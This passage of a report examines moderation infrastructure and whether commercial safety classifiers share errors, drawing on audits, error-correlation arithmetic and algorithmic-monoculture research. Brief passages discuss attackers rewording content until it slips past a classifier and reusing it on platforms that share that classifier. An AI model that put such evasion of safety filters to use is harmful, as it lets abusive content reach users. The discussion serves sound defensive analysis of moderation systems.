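Without shared lists, a victim would have to persuade each company separately to remove the same image, and moderators at each company would have to look at it. A small forum couldn't build a good list by itself, because it has access only to its own users' uploads and the law strictly limits who may keep such images. With a shared list, a trained specialist at the IWF can identify an image once and protect the users of many companies.

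Having too many systems also causes problems. Video fingerprints come in several formats, and a company using one format can't search a list in another. The Tech Coalition, NCMEC, Google, Meta and the child-safety organisation Thorn have worked together to hash known abuse videos in formats that more companies can use. They processed 435,000 videos in 2025.

Companies also share other warning signs. Through Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme, 31 companies shared nearly a million signals in 2025 and took action against 31,504 accounts. In one case, Meta shared signals from an investigation into a man suspected of producing and distributing abuse material. The payments company Block used them to find 18 linked accounts on Cash App, and Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. A classifier that looks at one message on one platform couldn't have linked those accounts.

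Corrections also spread through a shared list. When NCMEC deleted its 59 wrong entries, every company that updated its copy benefited.

These databases are an imperfect guide to what shared classifiers might do. A fingerprint list matches only material that somebody has already found, so it can't catch a new photograph or assess a student's question about paracetamol. A wrong entry affects one item and its close copies, and someone can delete it without changing anything else. A classifier assesses material that nobody has seen before, so a flaw in it can affect an unlimited number of messages. Its developer can't simply delete the flaw, and retraining may cause new mistakes elsewhere. Concentrix checked every item on NCMEC's list, but nobody can check every output a classifier might produce.

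### What ROOST offers

ROOST, the open-source safety organisation, wants to give small companies an alternative to commercial moderation software. Its main product for human moderators is Coop, which a deployer can run on its own machines for free. Coop sends flagged content to the right reviewer, records the decision, applies penalties and files reports of child abuse material with NCMEC. ROOST also offers Osprey, which looks for suspicious patterns of behaviour across accounts. The two don't yet work together, but ROOST is trying to connect them.

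According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, one organisation with tens of millions of users estimates that running its own copy of Coop cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. ROOST doesn't name the organisation or explain whether the estimate includes engineers' pay. A small forum that already spends little on tools might save nothing.

Coop makes a deployer less dependent on the company that provides its review software, but it still needs something to detect harmful content. ROOST worked for months with OpenAI, one of its funders, to help develop gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues that closed systems concentrate risk. Forums can keep using an open model they have downloaded, but if thousands adopted gpt-oss-safeguard, they would all depend on one company for the next version.

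Building alternatives is expensive, especially outside English. Few companies could alone carry out a project like the Tech Coalition's pilot to detect grooming in Korean. The pilot needed labels for more than four million lines of text and 50,000 conversations, and it relied on one member's in-house translation models to turn English examples into Korean. The classifier was still in internal testing when the coalition published its 2025 report.

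### Rules on critical suppliers

Financial regulators in the EU already supervise some technology companies because too many banks depend on them. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, three EU authorities can designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. According to PwC Legal, they consider how heavily the financial sector relies on the supplier, how easily customers could replace it and how much damage a disruption would cause. One of their main worries is an outage at a supplier that many banks share (Insurance Journal, 2025).

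The authorities named the first 19 companies in November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or any specialist moderation company.

DORA therefore reaches moderation only through finance. If a bank's chatbot uses Azure AI Content Safety, the classifier comes from a supplier under direct supervision. The bank's own duties, whoever supplies the classifier, include keeping a register of its technology suppliers and considering whether it relies too much on one of them. A children's forum that uses the same Microsoft classifier might benefit if supervision makes Azure more reliable, but DORA gives it no rights. The supervision concerns security and continuity of service, so a classifier could miss most grooming messages without breaching DORA.

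There appears to be no equivalent for social media, games or chatbots. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services, which can include faults in their moderation systems. It doesn't put the companies that supply their classifiers under direct supervision or limit how many platforms can rely on the same one.

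## Do different moderation tools make the same mistakes?

If one classifier misses a grooming message, another company's classifier might catch it. This is a reason for a deployer to run two classifiers and to want several suppliers in the market, but only if the classifiers miss different messages. Audits have found some of the same kinds of mistake at every commercial service they tested. There is much less evidence on whether the services make those mistakes on the same messages. Measurements from related tasks suggest that their errors probably overlap much more than they would by chance, but far from completely.

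### How much a second classifier helps

Two classifiers have correlated errors if they misjudge the same items more often than they would by chance. Suppose a children's forum uses two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful messages. If their misses are unrelated, the second classifier misses 10% of what the first one missed, so 1% of harmful messages get past both. If they always miss the same messages, 10% get past both, the same as with one classifier.

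The error correlation, r, shows where a pair falls between these extremes. To calculate it, the forum writes down a 1 for each harmful message a classifier missed and a 0 for each one it caught, then takes the ordinary correlation between the two classifiers' lists. If each classifier misses a share p of the harmful messages, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 10% and r = 0.24, the overlap is 0.01 + 0.24 × 0.09, or about 3.2%. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

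| Error correlation | Missed by both, out of 1,000 harmful messages | Share of the first classifier's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.24 | 32 | 68% |
| 0.56 | 60 | 40% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

A correlation of 0.24 sounds low, but it triples the number of harmful messages that get past both classifiers.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a general formula for how often two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong. The share of items is p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)), where r is the correlation between their errors. This share can't exceed the lower of the two error rates. If two classifiers miss 10% and 5% of harmful messages, both would miss the same 0.5% if their errors were unrelated, and the most they could both miss is 5%.

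The same formula works for false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, a classifier with a 2% false alarm rate wrongly flagged 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. If the forum blocked everything that either of two such classifiers flagged, it would wrongly block about 392 messages if their errors were unrelated, or 345 if their errors had a correlation of 0.24. Adding a second classifier catches more harm but can nearly double the false alarms.

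### Audits of commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used about five million queries to test how five commercial services handle hate speech. The results describe older models, because the tests ran between March and August 2024, before OpenAI introduced omni-moderation, and used Microsoft's older Azure Content Moderator.

All five services struggled with implicit hate, which belittles a group without using slurs and often without naming it. One test sentence ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. The table uses three of the audit's four datasets. ToxiGen contains implicit hate, much of it written by software, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains implicit hate from real posts. HateXplain consists of short posts with more explicit language.

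| Service | Hate missed, ToxiGen | Hate missed, SBIC | False alarms, SBIC | False alarms, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% | 25.1% | 12.9% | 44.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% | 22.4% | 50.3% | 76.8% |
| OpenAI moderation | 33.2% (probably about 54%) | 53.4% | 9.0% | 41.1% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 63.9% | 42.0% | 32.0% | 61.2% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 55.0% | 21.8% | 42.3% |

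The 33.2% miss rate given for OpenAI's service is probably a mistake. Half of the ToxiGen sentences are hateful, so a service's overall error rate should be the average of its miss rate and its false alarm rate, as it is for the other four services. OpenAI's service had a false alarm rate of 5.6% and got 70.3% of the sentences right, which implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

Google's service missed the least hate in SBIC, but it also flagged half of the harmless posts.

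Two of the researchers read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses to work out what had gone wrong. Implicit hate made up 19–28% of each service's misses. Counter-speech, which challenges hate speech and often repeats some of its words, made up 6–9% of each service's false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues also conclude that all the services over-flag reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. Their sample supports this less firmly, because it contains false alarms on reclaimed language from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft but not from Google or Perspective. Google and Perspective did over-flag slurs in other contexts.

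One likely cause is that the services rely heavily on words that name a group. The team swapped these words and kept the rest of each sentence the same. On average, a sentence scored 0.24 higher for hate with "gay" than with the equivalent word for the majority group. A classifier that treats "gay" as a sign of hate will flag harmless sentences that contain the word and can miss hateful ones that avoid it.

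Other failings were specific to one service. In ToxiGen, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were. In the word-swapping test, Amazon's service had the strongest bias against words for Muslims and Jews.

*Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier pilot that tested all of these services except Perspective, found the same mixture. Every service had trouble with implicit hate and over-flagged text about LGBTQ+ people, but Google's over-flagging was much worse than the others'. The pilot adds little independent support because the same team ran both audits and reused three of the datasets.

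### Do they fail on the same messages?

Two services can have the same weakness without making the same errors. If each misses half of all implicit hate, they could miss the same posts or entirely different ones.

The audit's averages limit how much the two services' errors could have overlapped. On ToxiGen, Amazon's service missed 51.9% of the hateful sentences and Perspective missed 75.4%. These rates add up to more than 100%, so the share of sentences that both missed must be at least 27%, and it can't be more than 51.9%. That range is consistent with a correlation anywhere from −0.55 to 0.59. If the errors were uncorrelated, a forum that used both services would still have let through 39% of this implicit hate, because each service missed so much.

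Hartmann and colleagues give a few examples of sentences that describe a group without insulting it and that every service except Perspective wrongly flagged. These examples show that some errors are shared, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common such errors are.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on the same 1.3 million sentences. Each sentence came from a template that combined one of 125 groups with a hateful, neutral or positive phrase, and some of the hateful ones also called for harm. Average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service.

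Tools that score the same sentence differently can still reach the same verdict, because a deployer could choose a lower threshold for Perspective than for Mistral. But adjusting thresholds wouldn't remove all the disagreement. OpenAI's moderation service gave sentences attacking Christians an average score of 0.814 and those attacking "woke people" only 0.417, while Mistral's gave them 0.970 and 0.943. At a threshold that catches most attacks on Christians, OpenAI's service would probably miss many attacks on woke people that Mistral's would catch.

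The systems also gave conflicting results for friendly sentences containing slurs, such as one calling everyone in a group great people. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes did the research, Mistral's moderation service and Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the slur as harmful whatever the context, while the other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. A second classifier could help identify this kind of false alarm.

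Products from the same company don't always behave alike. Mistral's moderation service and its general-purpose model, Mistral Large, both gave high and consistent scores. OpenAI's two systems were less similar. Its moderation service gave attacks on Christians an average score of 0.814, while GPT-4o gave them 0.588.

These are averages for groups of sentences, so they still don't show how often two systems were wrong about the same sentence. No one appears to have published a table of how often the main commercial services miss the same content. Any team that has run many classifiers on the same prompts, as Waibl and colleagues did for BELLS-O, could calculate one from the individual verdicts.

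### Equal accuracy, conflicting verdicts

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, found that even near-identical classifiers can disagree. They trained one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published classifier. At least two of the 35 disagreed on 34% of test items. In a second experiment, with 16 versions of a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, they found disagreement on 24%.

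The models disagreed more on sentences that had divided human labellers, but they also disagreed on some that every labeller had judged the same way. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who decides by flipping a coin. A harmless post that was removed might have stayed up if the company had used a different random seed.

The 34% figure overstates how independent the models are because it includes every item on which at least two of the 35 disagreed. A randomly chosen pair disagreed on only about 8% of items. On ToxiGen, that pairwise rate was 6.8%, and the published classifier got 83.4% of the sentences right.

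Those two numbers give a rough estimate of the error correlation. If two versions with this accuracy judge 1,000 sentences, each gets 166 wrong. They disagree on 68, and exactly one of them is wrong each time, so each has about 34 errors of its own and they share the other 132. If their errors were independent, they would share only about 28, so the correlation is about 0.75. The experiment therefore supports both sides of the argument, because retraining a classifier changes many individual verdicts but leaves most of the errors in place.

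*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared models built by different companies. Each model received Bluesky's moderation policy and labeled 4,000 posts, many of which included images. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 usually chose the same label. Their agreement was 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had moderated, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and it was higher on the other posts.

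The two models' disagreements followed a pattern. Qwen3.5 often labelled adult content as pornography when Gemma 4 gave it a milder sexual label, which might not matter to a forum that blocks both. Gemma 4 also labelled some posts rude that Qwen3.5 labelled safe, so the forum would have to decide which label to use for them. When two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision, they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

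A forum needs to know how often two models give the same wrong answer. High agreement alone isn't evidence of shared errors, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right.

### How errors come to be shared

Some messages are hard for every classifier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) traces this idea to research on software reliability. In one experiment, programmers independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

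Suppose 80% of harmful messages are plain and 20% are indirect, and two classifiers each miss 2% of the plain ones and 42% of the indirect ones. Each classifier then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are unrelated within each kind of message, they both miss 3.6% of all harmful messages, and their misses have a correlation of 0.28. Switching to a supplier with completely different software and data wouldn't remove this overlap unless the new classifier was better at catching indirect messages.

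Classifiers trained on the same data can also share mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a hate speech dataset in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one author wrote 90% of the racist ones. Two companies that trained on it could both build classifiers that recognise the habits of a few people. In the HateXplain posts that the team used for its word-swapping test, 85% of the sentences with a neutral word for a minority group were labelled as hate, so a classifier can score well on such data by treating the word itself as evidence of hate.

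Commercial vendors rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can only guess what it contains. In the 2024 pilot by Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon's service classified 92.2% of the comments published by Jigsaw correctly, against about 70% of those in ToxiGen. The team suspects that Amazon trained on Jigsaw's comments. If so, Amazon's service and Perspective were trained partly on the same labels. But Jigsaw's comments may simply be easier to classify, because they are long and explicit, and most of the services did better on them than on ToxiGen.

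Guard models from different suppliers can also share a base model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists the guard model Aegis 2.0 as a version of Meta's Llama, so a deployer that replaced Llama Guard 3 with Aegis would change suppliers but keep the same family of base models. Text written to get past one classifier can also get past others, especially if they share a base model.

Models that share a base can still make very different mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to both Llama Guard 4 and Llama 4, which they identify as its base model. Among about 350 rule-breaking posts that Bluesky had left up, Llama Guard 4 missed 48% and Llama 4 missed 7%, so at least 41% of the posts were missed by the guard model but caught by its base. Training a model to be a classifier can therefore change its errors a great deal, in this case for the worse.

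### Labels that come from another classifier

A classifier can also pass its errors to other models through the labels it produces. Perspective is the best-documented case. Hartmann and colleagues, in their paper on its closure, describe how researchers used Perspective's scores to label toxicity datasets, then trained new classifiers on those labels. Developers also used Perspective to filter training text, and researchers then used it to grade the models trained on that text.

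Suppose Perspective labels a set of test comments and wrongly marks 50 harmless ones as toxic, many of them in African-American English, which it tends to over-flag. A team trains a new classifier on other comments that Perspective labelled, and the new classifier repeats 40 of the 50 errors. If the team grades the new classifier against Perspective's labels, those 40 errors count as correct answers and the 10 comments it got right count as mistakes, so it would score higher if it copied Perspective more closely.

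If a developer removes all training text that Perspective flags, the language model is trained on less African-American English and becomes worse at processing it. Grading the model's output with Perspective won't reveal this, because Perspective only measures how toxic the output seems.

Detoxify, the open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's labels. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let labellers mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Detoxify probably learned this looser rule. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A forum that moves from Perspective to Detoxify would therefore probably still get many of the same false alarms.

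### Correlations among model judges

The clearest measurements of error correlation between companies' models come from using language models to judge other models' work, rather than from moderation. Developers often use such judges, for example to choose the better of two answers. In 2026, two research teams measured how often these judges make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created ten judges by using two styles of prompt with each of five small open-weight models from different companies. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. Hossain et al. calculate that the ten judges provide about as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges with unrelated errors.

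More accurate AI judges had more correlated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from competing companies, each chose correctly 91–93% of the time on a general dataset, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. On a dataset about the safety of replies, which is closer to moderation, they chose correctly only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60.

Errors overlapped far less when a large proprietary model was paired with a small open one, with an average correlation of 0.07, so a weak second classifier can be surprisingly useful. Suppose the main classifier misses 8% of harmful messages. If the second also misses 8% and the correlation is 0.56, 4.8% of harmful messages get past both. If the second misses 34% but the correlation is 0.07, only 3.6% do. The weaker classifier might still be a bad choice if it also raises many false alarms.

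Gorbett and colleagues are more doubtful about choosing a second model for its diversity. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the two models in a same-family pair both accepted 9.8% of the false statements, only slightly more than the 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%, mainly because some models were far more accurate than others.

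The two results are compatible. Reducing the correlation by 0.1 makes little difference if the new model is less accurate, but reducing it by 0.5 can outweigh a large loss of accuracy. Choosing a different brand doesn't guarantee either reduction, so a deployer has to test the pair of models it plans to use.

Judging is also a different task from moderation. A judge that picks between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, while a safety classifier evaluates one message at a time, and most of those messages are harmless. Vendors train classifiers on narrower data than is used for general-purpose models, which could make their errors more or less alike. These correlations show that buying from competing companies doesn't guarantee independent errors, but they don't measure how closely the errors of any two moderation services match.

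### Wrong labels can look like shared errors

Wrong labels in a test can also exaggerate how much the classifiers' mistakes overlap. If a harmless message is labeled harmful, every classifier that correctly passes it appears to make the same mistake.

Test data is to blame for apparent errors often enough to matter. Lenin and colleagues, who developed HaloGuard 2.0, examined 3,107 apparent errors by an early version. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences between the dataset's policy and their own. They had a reason to blame the tests, but Hartmann and colleagues, who weren't defending a product, also judged that 7–12% of the misses they read for each service weren't hateful.

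Labelling mistakes in a test can make two classifiers' errors look correlated when they are independent. Suppose a test has 1,000 messages labelled harmful, but 30 are actually harmless and both classifiers correctly pass them. Each classifier also misses 10% of the 970 harmful messages, independently of the other. Each then appears to miss 127 messages, and about 40 of these appear to be missed by both, which gives a correlation of 0.21.

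Wrong labels distort the measured correlation between classifiers' errors most when the classifiers make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their labels, and the correlation among the ten small judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226, but those judges were already wrong more than a third of the time. Wrong labels could matter much more for the three most accurate judges. If about 5% of the labels were wrong, judges this accurate could show a correlation of about 0.55 even if their real errors were unrelated.

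### How a deployer can measure the overlap

A deployer that wants a second classifier can measure how much the two classifiers' misses overlap by running both on its own messages that people have confirmed are harmful. It then divides the share that both miss by the share expected by chance. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for software checks, where 1 means the errors are unrelated. For two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful messages, a correlation of 0.24 between their misses gives a ratio of 3.2.

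The test needs many harmful messages. With 100, the deployer would expect one message to get past both classifiers if their errors were unrelated, and about three if the errors had a correlation of 0.24. That difference is too small to trust. With 1,000 messages, the expected numbers would be 10 and 32, which are easier to tell apart.

A forum that tests classifiers only on posts its current one flagged will have no posts that the current one missed, so it can't measure the overlap. It should also include posts that users reported or that moderators found by checking a random sample. It should calculate the overlap separately for grooming, self-harm and other serious categories, because a low average could hide a category in which both classifiers often make the same mistakes.

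It would be easier to start with the archive of Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues released. Researchers can run another classifier on the texts that also have human labels and count the errors it shares with Perspective, leaving out any datasets that Perspective itself labelled.

A deployer that knows how much its classifiers' mistakes overlap can decide what to do when they disagree. It could send those messages to human reviewers instead of blocking them all. If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful messages and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.24, they disagree on about 14% of harmful messages. If each also wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, with the same correlation, they disagree on about 3% of those. A small forum could review that many, but a service with millions of messages a day would need tens of thousands of reviews daily, and reviewers still wouldn't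 see the harmful messages that both classifiers missed.

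## Is it worse if everyone uses the same classifier?

Even the best classifier makes mistakes, and if every deployer uses it, they all make the same ones. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share components such as training data. The name comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out every field planted with the same crop. Most of the research is about hiring, and some of it doesn't apply to moderation, because a company has a fixed number of jobs to fill while a forum can publish as many posts as it likes.

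### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The firms then choose in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, there is an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that both firms would rationally buy, even though both would hire better people on average if neither bought it.

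This happens because a firm that chooses last from the shared ranking has to take the highest-ranked candidate left. If it uses its own evaluator, it gets an independent assessment, which may show that the best candidate is still available.

Suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. As in one of the paper's models, rankings closer to the true order are more likely. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. Each firm gains by buying the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both buy it, the best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% if both use their own evaluators.

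The loss from sharing an algorithm is often small. In an example with three firms, Kleinberg and Raghavan find that each firm's average hire is worth 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, with two firms, the loss is about 4%. They can construct much worse cases, but they also describe kinds of ranking error for which sharing makes no difference or helps.

The result depends on the firms competing for the same people. Forums rarely compete this way when they moderate, because one forum can delete a threat without stopping another from deleting it too. If every forum switches to a classifier that makes fewer errors on that forum's content, the total number of errors falls. Sharing a classifier doesn't by itself increase the number of errors, so the case against it has to be about who those errors harm.

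### Being shut out everywhere

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) call a decision arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims, as when an employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that a single employer who does this doesn't wrong the people it rejects, because applicants have no general right to a sensible decision. But if many employers use the same tool, it can shut the same person out of most opportunities, and harm on that scale needs a justification that an arbitrary rule lacks.

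Machine learning produces such rules easily. Creel and Hellman describe a system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but was recognising the word "PORTABLE", which one hospital's portable scanner stamped on its images. Toxicity classifiers that treat a group's name as a sign of hate make a similar mistake. Companies that train on the same data can share such mistakes, so Creel and Hellman warn that breaking up a dominant vendor may not be enough.

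Creel and Hellman argue that the seriousness of the harm depends on how complete the exclusion is and how important the opportunity is. By that standard, losing access to one gaming forum is minor, but being unable to discuss an illness on any forum could be serious.

Gomez and colleagues apply a stricter standard to speech, taken from an international human rights treaty that requires restrictions on expression to be necessary and have a basis in law. The treaty directly binds only states, not companies, but by its standard even one arbitrary removal is a problem. Their retrained classifiers also contradicted one another more often on LGBTQ topics than on text labelled as misogynistic or misandrist. Using a hundred different classifiers would reduce the exclusion that worries Creel and Hellman, but whether a forum published a particular post would depend even more on luck.

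Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a measure of this exclusion, which they call outcome homogenization. It is the same kind of ratio that Ghanem proposes for software checks, but it counts people:

share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the failures were unrelated

Suppose two systems assess the same four people, and each fails two of them. If they fail the same two, the observed share of people failed by both is 0.5. By chance, the expected share would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the ratio of observed to expected is 2.

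Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data increases the ratio. They trained three models on US census records to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from different people's. They repeated each comparison 25 times and ran similar tests on 1,000 German credit contracts and 21,790 law students. Sharing records usually made the models fail the same people more often but hardly changed their accuracy, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect.

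Sharing a base model had mixed effects. When the task was to spot earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities, models built on CLIP, OpenAI's image model, had less overlap in their failures than models trained from scratch. The team had predicted the opposite. In tests on text, a method that left 99.92% of the base model unchanged produced about as much overlap as one that could change all of it. How much two classifiers have in common is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together. The models in these experiments did different tasks, so the results don't measure how often competing moderation services misjudge the same message.

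The ratio becomes hard to interpret when there are many systems. If 100 forums share a classifier that fails 5% of people, the ratio is a number with 129 digits, because unrelated classifiers would almost never all fail the same person. For cases where people can choose a provider, Bommasani and colleagues suggest an alternative that amounts to dividing the share of people whom every provider fails by the failure rate of the best provider. The result is 1 for the 100 forums and would be almost 0 if their errors were unrelated.

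### A defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing changes which ten. Even when firms share an algorithm, an applicant rejected by one may be hired by another, because once a firm has hired its favourite, its runner-up may be the next firm's top choice.

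Whether a shared algorithm is more likely than separate ones to exclude a whole ethnic group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. One algorithm is more likely to be biased against the group than 90 algorithms are to all be biased against it. But Hedden and Raghavan argue that people can also miss out when no algorithm is biased against them. For example, someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite.

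They also see advantages in sharing an algorithm. Discrimination may be easier to find and fix when every outcome comes from one ranking. Firms can also keep the benefits of variety by sharing an ensemble, which combines several algorithms into one. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble made the best hires, firms with separate algorithms did nearly as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse.

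Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are practical for hiring, because someone would have to gather the information that different firms collect about each candidate. This is less of a problem in moderation, where several classifiers can read the same message.

The argument that assumes a fixed number of jobs mostly doesn't apply to moderation. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, varied algorithms would give each applicant a better chance of a job. They set this case aside because it would mean that variety creates jobs. But a forum usually uses a fixed threshold, and it can publish every post that passes. Their comparison with film awards is closer to moderation. One actor can win every prize, so identical juries would leave more actors with none.

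They expect award shows to avoid this, because nobody would watch a second show with the same winners. Forums have less reason to differ. A forum might attract people whom other forums wrongly block, but it gains little from catching a message that the others miss.

Some parts of moderation have a fixed capacity. If a forum's staff can review only 2,000 comments a month, switching classifiers changes which comments they read, but not how many.

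Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared algorithm may stop everyone from learning. If the best option does badly early on by chance, everyone who sees the same record may abandon it for good, while separate groups would probably not all give up on it. Similarly, forums might never learn that a shared classifier wrongly treats a new slang word as a threat, because if they all block the word, nobody sees how people use it in ordinary conversation. With different classifiers, some forums would publish it and find out. Hedden and Raghavan note that even a little random experimentation can reduce the problem, which forums can do by having people review a random sample of blocked posts.

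### One hundred platforms

Suppose people post each of 1,000 harmful messages on the same 100 platforms, and every platform's classifier misses 5% of them. The table compares four arrangements. In the last, each classifier misses 41% of the hardest tenth of the messages and 1% of the rest, so the average is still 5%. The errors of any two classifiers then have a correlation of about 0.30.

| Classifiers | Pass on every platform | Pass on at least one | Pass on none |
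|---|---|---|---|
| One, shared by all 100 platforms | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| Five, each used by 20 platforms, with unrelated errors | 0 | 226 | 774 |
| 100, with unrelated errors | 0 | 994 | 6 |
| 100, with some messages hard for all | 0 | 671 | 329 |

A message has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting past at least one of 100 unrelated classifiers and a practically zero chance (0.05¹⁰⁰) of getting past all of them. In every row, the platforms together publish 5,000 of the 100,000 copies, so the arrangements differ only in how those copies are spread.

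Some content does most of its harm once it gets through on a single platform. Anyone who finds a leaked intimate photo on one platform can save it and repost it, and anyone who gets bomb-making instructions from one chatbot no longer needs the other 99. The shared classifier is much better for this content, because it keeps 950 of the 1,000 messages off every platform, while 100 unrelated classifiers keep only six off every platform.

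The harm from a scam advert depends mainly on how many people see it. If the platforms are about the same size, all four arrangements do equally badly, and deployers should choose the most accurate classifier.

Shared errors are worse for a person whose harasser follows them from site to site. With one classifier, 50 of the 1,000 messages get through on every platform, so changing platforms doesn't help. With different classifiers, nearly every message gets through somewhere, but each appears on only five platforms on average.

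Using different classifiers also helps when only one of them needs to catch the abuse. Suppose an adult sends the same grooming message to children on two apps, and the apps warn each other about suspicious accounts, as members of the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme do. If the apps share a classifier, both miss the message 5% of the time. With separate classifiers, both miss it 0.25% of the time if their errors are unrelated, or 1.7% if some messages are hard for both. This doesn't help if the apps don't share warnings.

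Attackers can also keep trying new wordings until one gets through. If each wording has a 5% chance of getting past a classifier, this takes about 20 attempts on average. If 100 platforms share a classifier, the attacker can then use the successful wording on all of them. If the platforms use unrelated classifiers, getting through on all 100 would take about 2,000 attempts, but an attacker who needs only one platform could send a single wording to all of them and almost certainly get past at least one classifier.

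The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Suppose each classifier wrongly blocks 5% of harmless posts, and 1,000 harmless posts are sent to every platform. A shared classifier blocks 50 of them everywhere and allows the other 950 everywhere. If 100 platforms each use a different, unrelated classifier, 994 posts are blocked on at least one platform, but none is blocked everywhere.

Few people use 100 platforms, so a more realistic example is someone who could post on any of three forums. If the forums share a classifier, it blocks 5% of that person's harmless posts on all three. If they use different classifiers with unrelated errors, all three block one harmless post in 8,000. If some posts are hard for every classifier, as in the last row of the table, all three block about one in 145. Using different classifiers still helps a lot, but far less than it would if their errors were unrelated.

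Moving to another site is also harder for some people than for others. Someone who posts film reviews can easily find one, but a person with a rare disease may have only one active forum for it. If every classifier over-flags the same dialect, a person who writes in it may have the same trouble on any site.

All these comparisons assume equal accuracy. If deployers pooled their money and examples to build a shared classifier that missed only 3%, the platforms would publish 3,000 harmful copies instead of 5,000. For harms that grow with the number of copies, this would be a clear improvement, even though 30 messages would still get through on every platform.

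### Training several classifiers on the same data

Good labelled examples are scarce, so a developer might want to train several classifiers on one dataset without giving them all the same blind spots. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this is possible.

Retraining with new random choices can fix some errors, but not those that come from gaps in the data.

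Suppose one post in 10,000 uses a new code word for self-harm. A random dataset of 10,000 posts has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. In that case, classifiers trained on the dataset can't learn the word from it. With 50,000 posts, the chance of having no example falls to 0.7%.

When random choices cause most of the errors, Cohen and colleagues can limit how often all the classifiers fail together. Their guarantee requires a stable training method, meaning that with the same random choices, it usually gives the same verdict on a post even when it learns from a different dataset. Let q be the chance that one training run misjudges a particular post, and ρ the chance that changing the dataset changes the verdict. If q is below one half, the chance that k classifiers all misjudge the post is at most

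(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

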